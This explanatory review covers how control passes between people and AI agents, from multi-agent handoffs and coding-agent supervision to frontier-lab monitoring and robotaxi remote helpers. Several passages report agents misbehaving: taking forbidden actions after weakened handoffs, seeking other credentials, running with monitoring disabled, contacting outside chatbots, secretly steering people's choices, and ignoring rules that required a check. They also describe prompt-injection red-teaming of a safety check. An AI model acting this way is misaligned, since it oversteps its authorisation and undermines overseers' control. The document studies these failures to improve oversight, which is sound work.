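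In the paper's illustration, the handoff mentions the missing approval but describes it as a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline. The last agent acknowledges that the approval is missing but doesn't treat that as a reason to stop, and tries to send the summary.

The main experiment had 1,296 runs with six model configurations, and the reviewing agent identified the restriction correctly in all of them. The table gives some of the results.

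| How the handoff treated the restriction | Restriction weakened or lost | Agent chose the forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Passed it on in full | 0% | 0% |
| Left the next agent to deal with the approval | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Summarised it through several simulated stages | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Surrounded it with repeated assurances of low risk | 76.4% | 33.3% |
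| Summarised it in a format designed to preserve it | 27.8% | 0% |

These percentages don't estimate how often agents lose restrictions in ordinary use, because the tasks were artificial and most conditions deliberately put pressure on the restriction. The last agent was also told to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to let mere caveats stop it, which must have made forbidden actions more likely. The rate of forbidden actions varied widely between models, from 0% to 58.3% across the six configurations.

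Attempts to repair bad handoffs are more useful to a designer. Sun and colleagues describe a restriction in four parts: an instruction to stop, the condition that hasn't been met, who can resolve it, and what to do in the meantime. When they added all four to 64 handoffs and ran each through two versions of the last agent, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero.

They also tested the parts separately in newly written handoffs. Adding only the unmet condition reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% to 73.4%, while adding only the instruction to stop reduced them to zero. "Approval is missing" is therefore a poor way to hand over a restriction. "Do not send this until the security team approves it; ask them now" includes all four parts and is hardly any longer.

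Another remedy was to leave the bad handoff unchanged and tell the last agent to check for authorisation. This reduced forbidden actions to 1.6%, but the restriction was still weakened or missing in 95.3% of the handoffs. Anyone who later relied on the handoff without that instruction would face the original problem. A team should therefore examine what its agents pass on as well as what they finally do.

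### How much of the earlier work to pass on

*The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether handing over everything is safest, again by passing work from one language model to another, in this case coding agents. The experiment used 500 real software problems and two pairs of models, each with a cheaper, weaker model and a more expensive, stronger one. The models switched in either direction at one of seven points in the task, for a total of 58,000 runs.

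The new model always received the original task and any files the first model had edited. In some runs it also received the full record of the first model's work, and in others only a summary. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. The baselines differ by direction because each comparison includes only problems where a switch took place.

| What the new model received | Weaker to stronger, Claude | Weaker to stronger, GPT | Stronger to weaker, Claude | Stronger to weaker, GPT |
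|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 69.2 | 67.5 | 65.6 | 81.0 |
| Summary by the first model | 71.8 | 68.8 | 66.8 | 79.8 |
| Edited files only | 72.4 | 79.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |
| *Weaker model working alone* | 60.7 | 58.7 | 54.6 | 63.6 |
| *Stronger model working alone* | 79.2 | 83.7 | 75.8 | 85.8 |

The stronger model did best when it took over without the record of the weaker model's work, but the weaker model did worse when it took over without the stronger model's record. A plausible explanation is that a good record guides a weaker successor, while a poor one leads a stronger successor to repeat the earlier mistakes.

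Long records also cost money, because the new model has to process them at every step. With the Claude models, handing the full record to the stronger model cost $1.61 per problem. Throwing away the weaker model's work and starting again cost $0.90, including the wasted work, and would have solved more problems. (The researchers calculated the result of starting again from the stronger model's solo runs.)

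Passing on less isn't always better. In tasks where the user revealed the requirements gradually, the stronger Claude model recovered 86% of its advantage over the weaker one with the full record, compared with 47% in the coding tasks. The stronger GPT model recovered about 96% in web research, where the weaker model's searches had already found useful evidence. Ganz and colleagues ran each coding configuration only once per problem, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs.

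The two sets of experiments removed different things, which is why they may seem to disagree about the danger of leaving things out. Sun and colleagues weakened a restriction that the last agent couldn't look up elsewhere. The coding models lost their predecessor's reasoning but kept the goal and the current state of the work. This suggests passing on the goal, the state and every restriction in full, and including the earlier reasoning only when its source is reliable.

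Neither experiment included a human receiver. An expert taking over from a struggling agent may also do better to look at the problem before reading the agent's theory of it, but that would need testing with people.

### Who may start a handoff

In *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, Banik and Hovakimyan (2026) propose that control should pass from the person to the agent only if both agree, but that the person may take over from the agent without its agreement. The agent can ask the person to take over, but it keeps control until the person does, so the machine still has a controller if nobody hears the request.

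These rules fit most teams in which the person has the higher authority, but they fail when the person cannot agree to a handover. The automatic system that prevents F-16 fighters from flying into the ground takes control without the pilot's permission, because the pilot may have passed out. It returns control once the aircraft is clear. Such an exception needs a narrow trigger that the pilot knows in advance, or it becomes another source of mode confusion.

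### Keeping control from bouncing back and forth

If a team always gave control to whoever seemed slightly better at the moment, control could switch every few seconds. Each switch takes attention and risks a mistake. Banik and Hovakimyan therefore compare the expected future cost under each controller and add a switching cost for any party that acts to change control.

Suppose an agent is flying the drone. The expected cost of the rest of the flight, in delays and damage, is 10 if the agent continues and 8 if the responder takes over. Switching adds a cost of 1.5 for the responder, who has to stop other work, and 1 for the agent, which has to slow down and prepare. The responder might also take over without the agent's agreement, which avoids the agent's switching cost. But people don't always do this, so the model includes the person's override propensity, the probability that they intervene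 when the agent hasn't asked them to.

| Option | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| The agent keeps control | 10 | 10 |
| Both agree to a handoff | 8 + 1.5 + 1 | 10.5 |
| The responder overrides, with a propensity of 90% | 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 10 + 1.5 | 9.7 |
| The responder overrides, with a propensity of 50% | 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 + 1.5 | 10.5 |

The responder is the better pilot, but an agreed handoff would lose 2.5 and gain only 2, so the agent should keep control. If the responder were already flying, they should keep control unless the agent became better by more than 2.5. Engineers call this gap between the two switching points hysteresis.

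Suppose the responder's advantage over the next few minutes is 2, then −1, then 1.5, then −0.5 and finally 3. Control would change hands five times if switching carried no penalty, but with a penalty, an agreed handoff happens only once, at the end.

An override is worthwhile in this example only if the responder's propensity is above 75%. Banik and Hovakimyan also derive a more general threshold, the person's switching cost divided by the sum of both switching costs. Here it is 1.5 ÷ 2.5, or 60%. Below this threshold, relying on an override is never the lowest-cost option, however much better the responder would be. The designer should then alert the responder or make it easier for them to step in.

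Anyone who uses the model should compare the total costs directly, as in the table, because the paper's switching conditions sometimes give a different answer. For example, with a propensity of 50% and a gain of 2.2 from human control, following those conditions leads to an agreed handoff that costs 2.5.

The model also applies the same switching penalty to the responder whether or not the agent has agreed to the handoff. In practice, someone who grabs the controls may miss the warning about the faulty sensor or the helicopter. The model can therefore underestimate the risk of an override, especially when the agent has important information that the person lacks.

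The propensity is hard to interpret as well. Banik and Hovakimyan suggest estimating it by counting how often a person intervenes when they have the chance. But a low count could mean either that the person isn't paying attention or that the agent is flying well.

The test of the method was a simulated drone descending to a set height, with a simulated person.

| Who had control | Total cost | Average number of switches |
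|---|---|---|
| The agent throughout | 45.6 | 0 |
| The person throughout | 43.2 | 0 |
| The person whenever the error was large | 55.3 | 0.92 |
| Whoever the new method chose | 40.5 | 1.8 |

The new method's cost was 6% lower than leaving the person in control and 11% lower than leaving the agent in control. (Banik and Hovakimyan's conclusion gives reductions of 35% and 47%, which don't match their own results.) Switching control in response to large errors was the worst strategy, even though it switched about half as often as the new method, so the number of switches alone doesn't explain its poor performance. The entire flight lasted three seconds, about as long as drivers take on average to begin responding to a takeover alarm, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would work with a real person.

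A simpler safeguard is a minimum time between changes of control. This suits routine handoffs, but a responder who has just returned control to the drone must still be able to take over immediately if they see it heading for a wall.

### When both steer at once

Blending avoids the handoff by combining both inputs continuously. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, give the usual formula:

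command = (1 − *a*) × person's input + *a* × agent's input

When *a* is 0, the person has full control, and when it is 1, the agent does. The value may stay fixed or change during the task, for instance as the agent becomes more confident about what the person wants.

Blending is useful when the person knows where to go but can't give a precise command. Farhadi and colleagues review a robotic arm by Jain and Argall that people controlled with a joystick or by sipping and puffing on a tube. Suppose someone wants to move such an arm straight towards a cup, but a tremor makes their input swing between 20 degrees left and 20 degrees right. The agent recognises the cup and aims 2 degrees to the right of it. With *a* at 0.5, the arm swings only between 9 degrees left and 11 degrees right, and the person can still change its direction.

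The agent's help depends on its guess about the person's goal. If the person is reaching for a glass 30 degrees to the right and the agent still aims for the cup, the blended command points between the two, at 16 degrees. Farhadi and colleagues warn that misreading a person's intent causes frustrating conflicts, and that frequently overriding their input without a clear reason can damage trust.

Averaging can also turn two safe commands into a dangerous one. A vehicle heading straight for an obstacle might need to turn at least 15 degrees left or right to miss it. If the person steers 20 degrees left and the agent steers 20 degrees right, setting *a* to 0.5 sends the vehicle straight into the obstacle. Giving one of them more influence doesn't help much, because the vehicle turns far enough only if *a* is at most 0.125 or at least 0.875. A system that gradually shifts control to the agent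 as the obstacle gets closer would pass through the whole dangerous range.

The agent therefore has to choose a side before it blends its input with the person's. It could detect that the person is going left, plan its own route on the left and then help them steer it. It should also check that the combined command is safe, since checking each input separately would have approved both turns. If the person and the agent still disagree and there is no time to resolve it, the vehicle should follow only one of them. The designer has to decide which one has that authority before the vehicle sets off.

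## How much control do people give to software agents at work?

Most of the usage evidence comes from programmers, because they were the first to use coding agents at work on a large scale and their sessions leave detailed records. A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading and editing a project's files and running commands on the user's computer. Users decide much of the agent's authority in a settings menu and can change it during a task, whereas the designer of a shared steering system must decide before the vehicle moves who has final control.

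### Four ways to supervise an agent

A programmer who wants an agent to add a search box to a website can approve each action before the agent takes it, approve a plan and leave the details to the agent, let the agent run and interrupt it if it goes wrong, or review only the finished code. Computer-use agents, which operate a browser or other programs for their user, allow the same four arrangements. Reviewing only the result is riskier with these agents, because a customer may read an agent's mistaken email before anyone checks it.

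How much approval an agent needs matters most when the programmer stops paying attention, as with levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. An agent that needs approval for each action waits, while other agents continue working.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) describe an agent's autonomy by the role it leaves to the user. They list five roles, ordered from the least autonomous agent to the most.

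| User's role | What the user might do about the search box |
|---|---|
| Operator | Write the code and ask the agent to explain a file |
| Collaborator | Write part of the code while the agent writes the rest |
| Consultant | Tell the agent which pages the search should cover when it asks |
| Approver | Allow or refuse the steps the agent proposes |
| Observer | Watch the agent work and stop it if necessary |

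The approver comes just before the observer in this order, even though approving every action may feel like tight control. The agent chooses each step, and the programmer can only approve or reject it. Someone who rewrites the agent's plan may have more influence over the result, even if they approve nothing afterwards.

People also find it hard to apply the roles to themselves. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, tried the roles in a pilot developer survey, but participants took a long time to work out what the options meant. The researchers replaced them with a five-point scale from close supervision to independent work. Choosing one role is probably also difficult because a programmer can move through several in an hour.

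### Who makes which decisions

In *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic measured how users and its coding agent, Claude Code, divide decisions. A model read about 400,000 sessions, listed the meaningful decisions in each and attributed them to the user or the agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

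People who knew more about a task handed over more of it. Each instruction from a user whom the model rated a novice set off about five actions by the agent, compared with 12 for an expert. Experts may give clearer instructions, which let the agent go further before it needs another. (The model judged expertise partly by how precise the instructions were, so this explanation is a little circular.)

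How much autonomy people give agents seems to depend much more on the person than on the kind of work. Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities. As expected, more developers gave agents high autonomy in testing (53%) than in planning (34%). But differences between activities explained only 2.1% of the variation in the ratings, while differences between developers explained 27.6%. Two colleagues may therefore give an agent very different amounts of freedom on the same task, and an employer may be wrong to assume that its staff keep tighter control of security work than of documentation.

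### Approving less and interrupting more

Supervision also changes with experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, so that the agent never stopped for permission. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose as well, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn lasts from the moment the agent starts working until it stops.)

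Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving actions beforehand to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but other factors could contribute. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some of the rise may only reflect users learning that they can change this. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction, and people who dislike the agent may give up early, leaving the more trusting users in the later figures.

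An interruption doesn't always show that somebody was checking the agent's work. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction (32%), but 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

A typical session has about four turns of roughly ten actions each. Someone who approves every action gets up to 40 chances to stop the agent. Someone who interrupts 9% of turns would stop it at least once in about 31% of such sessions, if the turns are independent. Interrupting can replace approving only if those few interruptions come at the right moments, which these rates don't measure.

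A second set of records, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), contains sessions that open-source developers chose to publish. The first version came out in April 2026, and by September the collection had grown to almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects. Users interrupted the agent or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts, which initially seems very different from the first set of records.

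| Claude Code sessions | Anthropic | Baumann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| User interrupts during a turn | 5% of turns for new users, about 9% for experienced ones | About 4.5% |
| User corrects or rejects the work after a turn | Not counted | About 46% |
| Agent stops to ask the user something | More often than users interrupt | About 3% |
| Median length of a turn | About 45 seconds | About 20 seconds |
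| Period | Late 2025 to early 2026 | February to September 2026 |

Most of the gap in users' behaviour comes from what the researchers counted. Baumann and colleagues counted pushback as well as interruptions. Pushback means that the user's next message corrects the agent, rejects its work or reports a failure. Their users interrupted the agent slightly less often than the beginners in Anthropic's study did.

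The gap in the agent's own questions is harder to explain. Baumann and colleagues appear to count only questions the agent asks through a dedicated tool, so they would miss a question at the end of an ordinary reply. Anthropic's list of reasons for stopping is broad, including gathering test results and requesting login details. Claude Code also changed between the two periods.

The samples differ too. Anthropic covered all interactive use of its product. Baumann and colleagues studied early adopters of a tool that records coding sessions, and about 16% of the sessions came from the project that develops the tool. Sessions in which the user threw away everything the agent produced left no record, so the true rate of pushback may be higher.

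A pushback rate of about a half doesn't mean that half the work was bad. A model rated the sessions for success, and 87.5% of them scored at least 50 out of 100. Much of the pushback is probably ordinary steering by people who find it easier to react to a draft than to specify everything in advance. They could also reject the result, and only about 59% of the code that agents wrote ended up in the finished work. (The agents themselves rewrote some of the rest.)

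Reviewing only the result can let problems through. In 41% of sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the finished code, and a scanning program found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines of that code. The rate was 0.15 where people and agents both wrote code and 0.12 where people wrote all of it. The projects may have differed in other ways, so these rates don't establish that handing over the writing caused the weaknesses. Users pushed back about as often in all three kinds of session, so frequent correction evidently didn't eliminate the difference.

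### Do people read what they approve?

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Anthropic suspects approval fatigue, in which people see so many requests that they stop reading them.

The approval rate alone is weak evidence for this. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests and someone who never looks would approve 100%, so the rate hardly distinguishes them. The 3% that users refuse could be the right ones or an almost random selection. The share of dangerous requests that people refuse would be a more useful figure. Wu and colleagues also point out that approving without a close look can be reasonable when an action is familiar or carries little risk.

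Anthropic tried to measure how people respond to dangerous commands with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research firm. Partway through a coding session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with those of its automatic check, a separate model that blocks proposed actions that look harmful or go beyond what the user asked for. The results below are derived from Anthropic's totals.

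| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands and the check caught 89%. Using both would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is much better evidence of fatigue than the 97% figure.

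However, Anthropic ran this comparison on its own product, shortly before making the check the default. The testers may have been careless because they had no code of their own to lose, or careful because they knew someone was evaluating them, so their 13.6% is a poor estimate for an engineer guarding a live database. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. Anthropic also concedes that switching to the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully.

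Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But users chose between the two, and these percentages apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety systems had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of automatic ones, the overall rates of harm would be 0.063% and 0.072%, and manual approval would look slightly safer.

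Outside firms working for Anthropic have also tested the check. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the check in response, and the check's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, using hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent. No attack succeeded with the check running. Neither firm compared the check with human approval, so the claim that it outperforms people rests on Anthropic's own studies.

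In August 2026 Anthropic made the check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. The agent used to stop at the next prompt if the user wasn't paying attention, but now it continues unless the check blocks it. After repeated blocks, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

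The new default is easiest to justify for people who had already stopped reviewing. A quarter of interactive sessions were starting with permission checks switched off, and almost any competent check is an improvement for those users. The default is hardest to justify for a careful reviewer who sees only a few prompts a day.

Users respond differently to plans, rejecting 39% of those that Claude Code submits for approval. The comparison with permission prompts is loose, since users may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. But the records that Baumann and colleagues collected show a similar pattern. The agent's last action was to finish a plan in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted, although finishing a plan makes up only 0.1% of all actions.

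Developers in Wu and colleagues' survey also intervened mainly to redirect the agent. When asked why they intervened, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task and 51% said it had changed more than they requested, while only 34% said it was about to run a risky command. This suggests asking people to make a few decisions about what the agent should do, rather than dozens about individual commands whose effects they may struggle to predict.

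### What would persuade developers to let go

Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy, and sorted 175 answers. The most common request was for reliable work, in 66% of the answers, but 59% asked for at least one of three other qualities.

| Quality | What developers wanted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Observable | The agent shows what it is doing and why | 35% |
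| Bounded | The agent works within limits on access and permissions | 34% |
| Reversible | People can limit or undo the damage from its mistakes | 19% |

An agent needs fewer approval prompts when its actions are reversible and their effects are contained. If it works on a separate copy of the project with no access to anything else, it doesn't need permission for each deletion, because the programmer can throw the copy away. Throwing away the copy can't unsend an email or contain a leaked password, so limits on those actions have to be in place beforehand.

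Developers' practices differ from what they request. Only 20% of those surveyed kept or audited records of their agents' actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 67% for the other respondents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Reviewing the code can't replace reviewing the actions, because a command that exposes a password may leave no trace in the code.

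Developers who knew of the dangers weren't more cautious. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavier users might both hear of more problems and approve more casually. The data are self-reported, so they can't show how many harmful actions developers let through.

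### An agent that adjusts its own freedom

Fixed settings can't adjust to a developer who trusts an agent with one part of a project but not another. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) describe a coding agent that uses its user's responses to learn when to ask. They first surveyed 21 engineers. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

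Hedwig describes each proposed action by 13 features, including the size of the change, its importance for security, and how often the user has approved or refused similar actions. It calculates a score from these features and, depending on the score, acts silently, acts and mentions the action in a summary, or asks the user first. Three refusals about one file make it more likely to ask about that file, while five approvals of changes to another file make it less likely to ask about that one. Users can also set hard limits, such as a folder the agent must never edit, which apply whatever Hedwig has learned. They can withdraw a freedom the agent has gained, without resetting everything else.

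Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two small programming tasks with 11 file changes. They gave Hedwig the invented decisions of a cautious developer and then those of a permissive one, and gave Claude Code written rules expressing the same preferences. Another language model judged which changes the agents should ask about.

| Simulated developer | Changes that needed a question | Hedwig's questions | Claude Code's questions |
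|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | 6, including all 4 needed | 2, both needed |
| Permissive | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Hedwig was safer for the cautious developer, since Claude Code made two changes without asking, even though its rules required a check. But Hedwig adapted only modestly, asking one developer six questions and a very different developer four. Shukla and colleagues deliberately kept some questions even for trusting users. The test covered only 11 changes and involved no real users, so it mainly shows that the mechanism runs.

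A more serious problem with learning from approvals is that users may approve prompts without reading them. In the test, an approval rate of 90% or more counted as a preference for fewer questions. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, so the average user would qualify whether or not they read them. An agent that learned from careless approvals would ask inattentive users fewer questions. Hedwig also records how carefully a developer reviews changes, which might help, but nobody has tested whether this record can distinguish trust from inattention.

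### What AI companies still keep for people

The companies that build the most advanced models use agents to help develop the next ones. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) examine how far this has gone. They use "handoff" to mean the lasting delegation of a company's AI research to agents, not a change of control during one task. They work at Apollo Research and aim to persuade governments to require more disclosure, so they emphasise the risks. Their figures come largely from the companies.

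Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude had written over 90% of the code added to the company's own software. It also reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% six months earlier. Leading here means completing most of a task from a broad request while people supervise, correct and approve the work. People still choose what to request, which is a large part of what leading usually involves.

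Agents' work is now also reviewed largely by agents. Automatic monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, or one to two in every 1,000. People read about 50 of those, which is one in every one to two million of all transcripts. That could be enough if the monitors reliably pick out the worst cases, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of how well human reviewers catch what the monitors miss. A serious incident could also overwhelm the reviewers. At 50 a week, they would need almost two years to read 5,000 urgent flags, though a company would presumably bring in more people.

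People keep the broadest decisions. They still set the general direction of research, and senior staff or safety committees make the consequential decisions to proceed or stop, such as whether to release a model. But the range of decisions left to people is shrinking. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and people contributed little beyond the overall direction.

It is also unclear which of these decisions companies will continue to reserve for humans. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions but hasn't said which. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to publish a list of such decisions, which might include large training runs, internal use of new models, and any weakening of agent monitoring.

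Even when a decision is reserved for a person, their approval can become a formality. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option their agent was secretly promoting. They suggest giving decision-makers some deliberately flawed proposals and counting how many they reject. Anthropic's experiment used the same idea with its dangerous command, and it would be just as useful for executives as for programmers.

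Any allocation of control also depends on the agent keeping to it. Anthropic has recorded one agent that misread an instruction and deleted shared versions of a project, and another that met a login error and began searching for other credentials. Pistillo and colleagues report that agents at OpenAI have launched deployments with monitoring disabled. The right to stop an agent helps only if people can use it quickly. When an OpenAI agent found a way to contact an outside chatbot, a monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to end the run.

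## What changes with many people and many agents?

Someone supervising one agent can respond as soon as it needs help, but someone supervising ten has to leave most of them alone at any moment. The number of agents a person can manage therefore depends largely on how long each can work without attention.

### How many agents one person can run

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, turned this into a simple estimate. Neglect time is how long an agent keeps working acceptably after a person last dealt with it. Interaction time is how long the person needs to get it working again. The number of agents one person can run at once, known as fan-out, is then

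fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

If a drone can fly alone for 20 minutes and takes 4 minutes to redirect, one responder can run six drones. While the first drone flies alone, the responder redirects the other five, then returns to the first just as it needs redirecting again.

This number is easy to improve without improving the team. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because the robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but this doesn't help if the aim is to reach a target quickly. A robot that accepts instructions in formal logic might run alone for hours, but writing the instructions could take longer than the time saved. A person can also have enough attention for more robots than the task can use, such as a third robot when there are only two places to search.

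Interaction time is also likely to rise as the team grows. In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood divided this time into choosing which robot to attend to, recalling what that robot was doing, working out what it should do next, and giving the command. More robots make the choice harder, and when their situations are more varied, the operator takes longer to recall what each one was doing. If each extra drone added half a minute to every interaction, the responder could keep up with only four drones instead of six.

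Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by placing simulated robots at random and timing how long they ran before getting stuck. These figures were consistently too high because people redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end, or gave it short errands because they didn't trust it with long ones. The researchers got better results by timing how long a robot made progress after each command, ending the measurement if the user gave it another. A claim that an agent can run alone for eight hours is therefore a poor guide to how many such agents a person can supervise, unless people actually leave it alone for that long.

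### When requests arrive together

The estimate also assumes that the agents need help one at a time. In practice, two drones may need help in the same minute and none in the next ten. The table uses the same averages of 20 and 4 minutes, but both times vary randomly, following the exponential distribution used earlier for people's reply times.

| Drones | Average wait for help | Average number working | Share of time the responder is busy |
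|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 minutes | 2.4 | 47% |
| 6 | 5.7 minutes | 4.0 | 81% |
| 10 | 16.7 minutes | 4.9 | 98% |

If the drones took turns perfectly, five of the six would be working while the responder redirected the sixth. When their timing is random, on average only four are working and more than one is waiting, even though the responder is idle about a fifth of the time. Adding four more drones increases the average number working by less than one and nearly triples the wait.

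Even this calculation holds only if the drones run into trouble independently. If a dust cloud stops all six at once, the last one waits 20 minutes for the responder. Neglect time is an average over ordinary conditions, so it doesn't predict this delay.

### How remote helpers work with driverless taxis

Driverless taxi fleets face the same problem on public roads. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's cars send questions to remote helpers in ambiguous situations. The car keeps driving itself throughout and can use or reject the helper's answer. The helpers don't watch the cars continuously or steer them, so no one has to take over a moving car remotely without warning.

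In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 helpers on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If all the cars were on the road and each answer took one minute, the fan-out formula would allow each car to request help after every 42 minutes of driving. Nobody outside the company can check whether the real figure is close to this. When US Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their helpers intervene, none would tell him, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

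The same report casts doubt on how much protection the right to reject advice provides. In a case that federal investigators examined, a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a helper. The car had control in the sense that it did the driving, but the helper's answer determined what it did. (Practice also varies between companies. Tesla's helpers can take over and drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour.)

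### The San Francisco power failure

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car asked a helper to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo (2026) told state regulators that the cars wait until a helper handles the request.

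The same strategy failed in Electric Elves, where Friday asked its owner and waited indefinitely. Waymo had adopted the checks out of caution when its service was new, and they had worked during smaller outages. The times below come from Waymo's answer to the regulators and from text messages described in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis* (2026).

| Time | What happened |
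|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic lights fail; the cars have no notable trouble for several hours |
| 3:00 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:46 pm | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
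| 8:24 pm | The chief executive tells the mayor that all the locations are clear |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted under the regulator's definition as needing outside help. Over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo notes that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

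SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's summary of a later city hearing, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That figure probably counts stops rather than cars, since only 829 cars were in the area. The summary also describes consequences that Waymo's figures leave out. Waymo cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one at the substation. Workers had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

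The 96% figure is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. For a single car at a dark junction, waiting for confirmation is cautious and delays a few people. When many cars wait, the delay falls mostly on people outside them, and it grows as the queue of questions lengthens.

A commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, observes that some of the stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing a junction could mean moving particular cars first. A helper who deals with each car's question separately may not see that the order matters.

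### More helpers or fewer questions

Fortune (2025) reported that the vehicle-safety researcher Philip Koopman thought the trouble was an "operational management failure", not a software fault in the cars. The timeline supports him, because the lights had been failing for five hours before the requests surged. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

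Extra helpers would shorten the queue but might not shorten it enough. Suppose all 829 cars had asked a one-minute question at the same moment, and all 70 helpers had been free to answer. The last cars would have waited 11 minutes. With twice as many helpers they would still have waited five. (This is only to give a sense of scale, since 829 is a total for the whole period and the staffing figure is from two months later.)

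Answering a shared question once is much quicker than answering it separately for each agent. Waymo has introduced an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. One decision about the region can then replace hundreds of decisions about junctions. However, a mistake in that decision would affect every car in the region, so it deserves more care than an answer to a single car.

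The remaining questions also need an order of priority. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* tested rules for choosing among waiting questions, and Waymo told the city that it had created a kind of triage system. Responding to a car in front of a fire engine before one beside an empty kerb reduces harm even if the average wait stays the same.

Accounts differ on whether the queue was the whole problem. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reported that cars lost contact with the company when the mobile network failed. Waymo's answer to the regulators does not mention this. If they did lose contact, more helpers could not have reached those cars. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor, told CBS that the cars could have pulled over without a connection and that less human involvement would make them safer. That is plausible for a dark traffic signal,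 which the cars usually handled alone, but it depends on the car recognising what has gone wrong.

A fix for power failures won't necessarily help with the next event that affects every car at once. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reported that Waymo paused its service in the city again in November 2026, after cars blocked junctions during heavy flooding.

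### One commander and a hundred robots

DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested much larger teams in its OFFSET programme, in which swarms of ground robots and drones carried out missions at urban training sites. *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studied one team's swarm commander during the final field exercise. The commander's estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but the commander still completed the missions.

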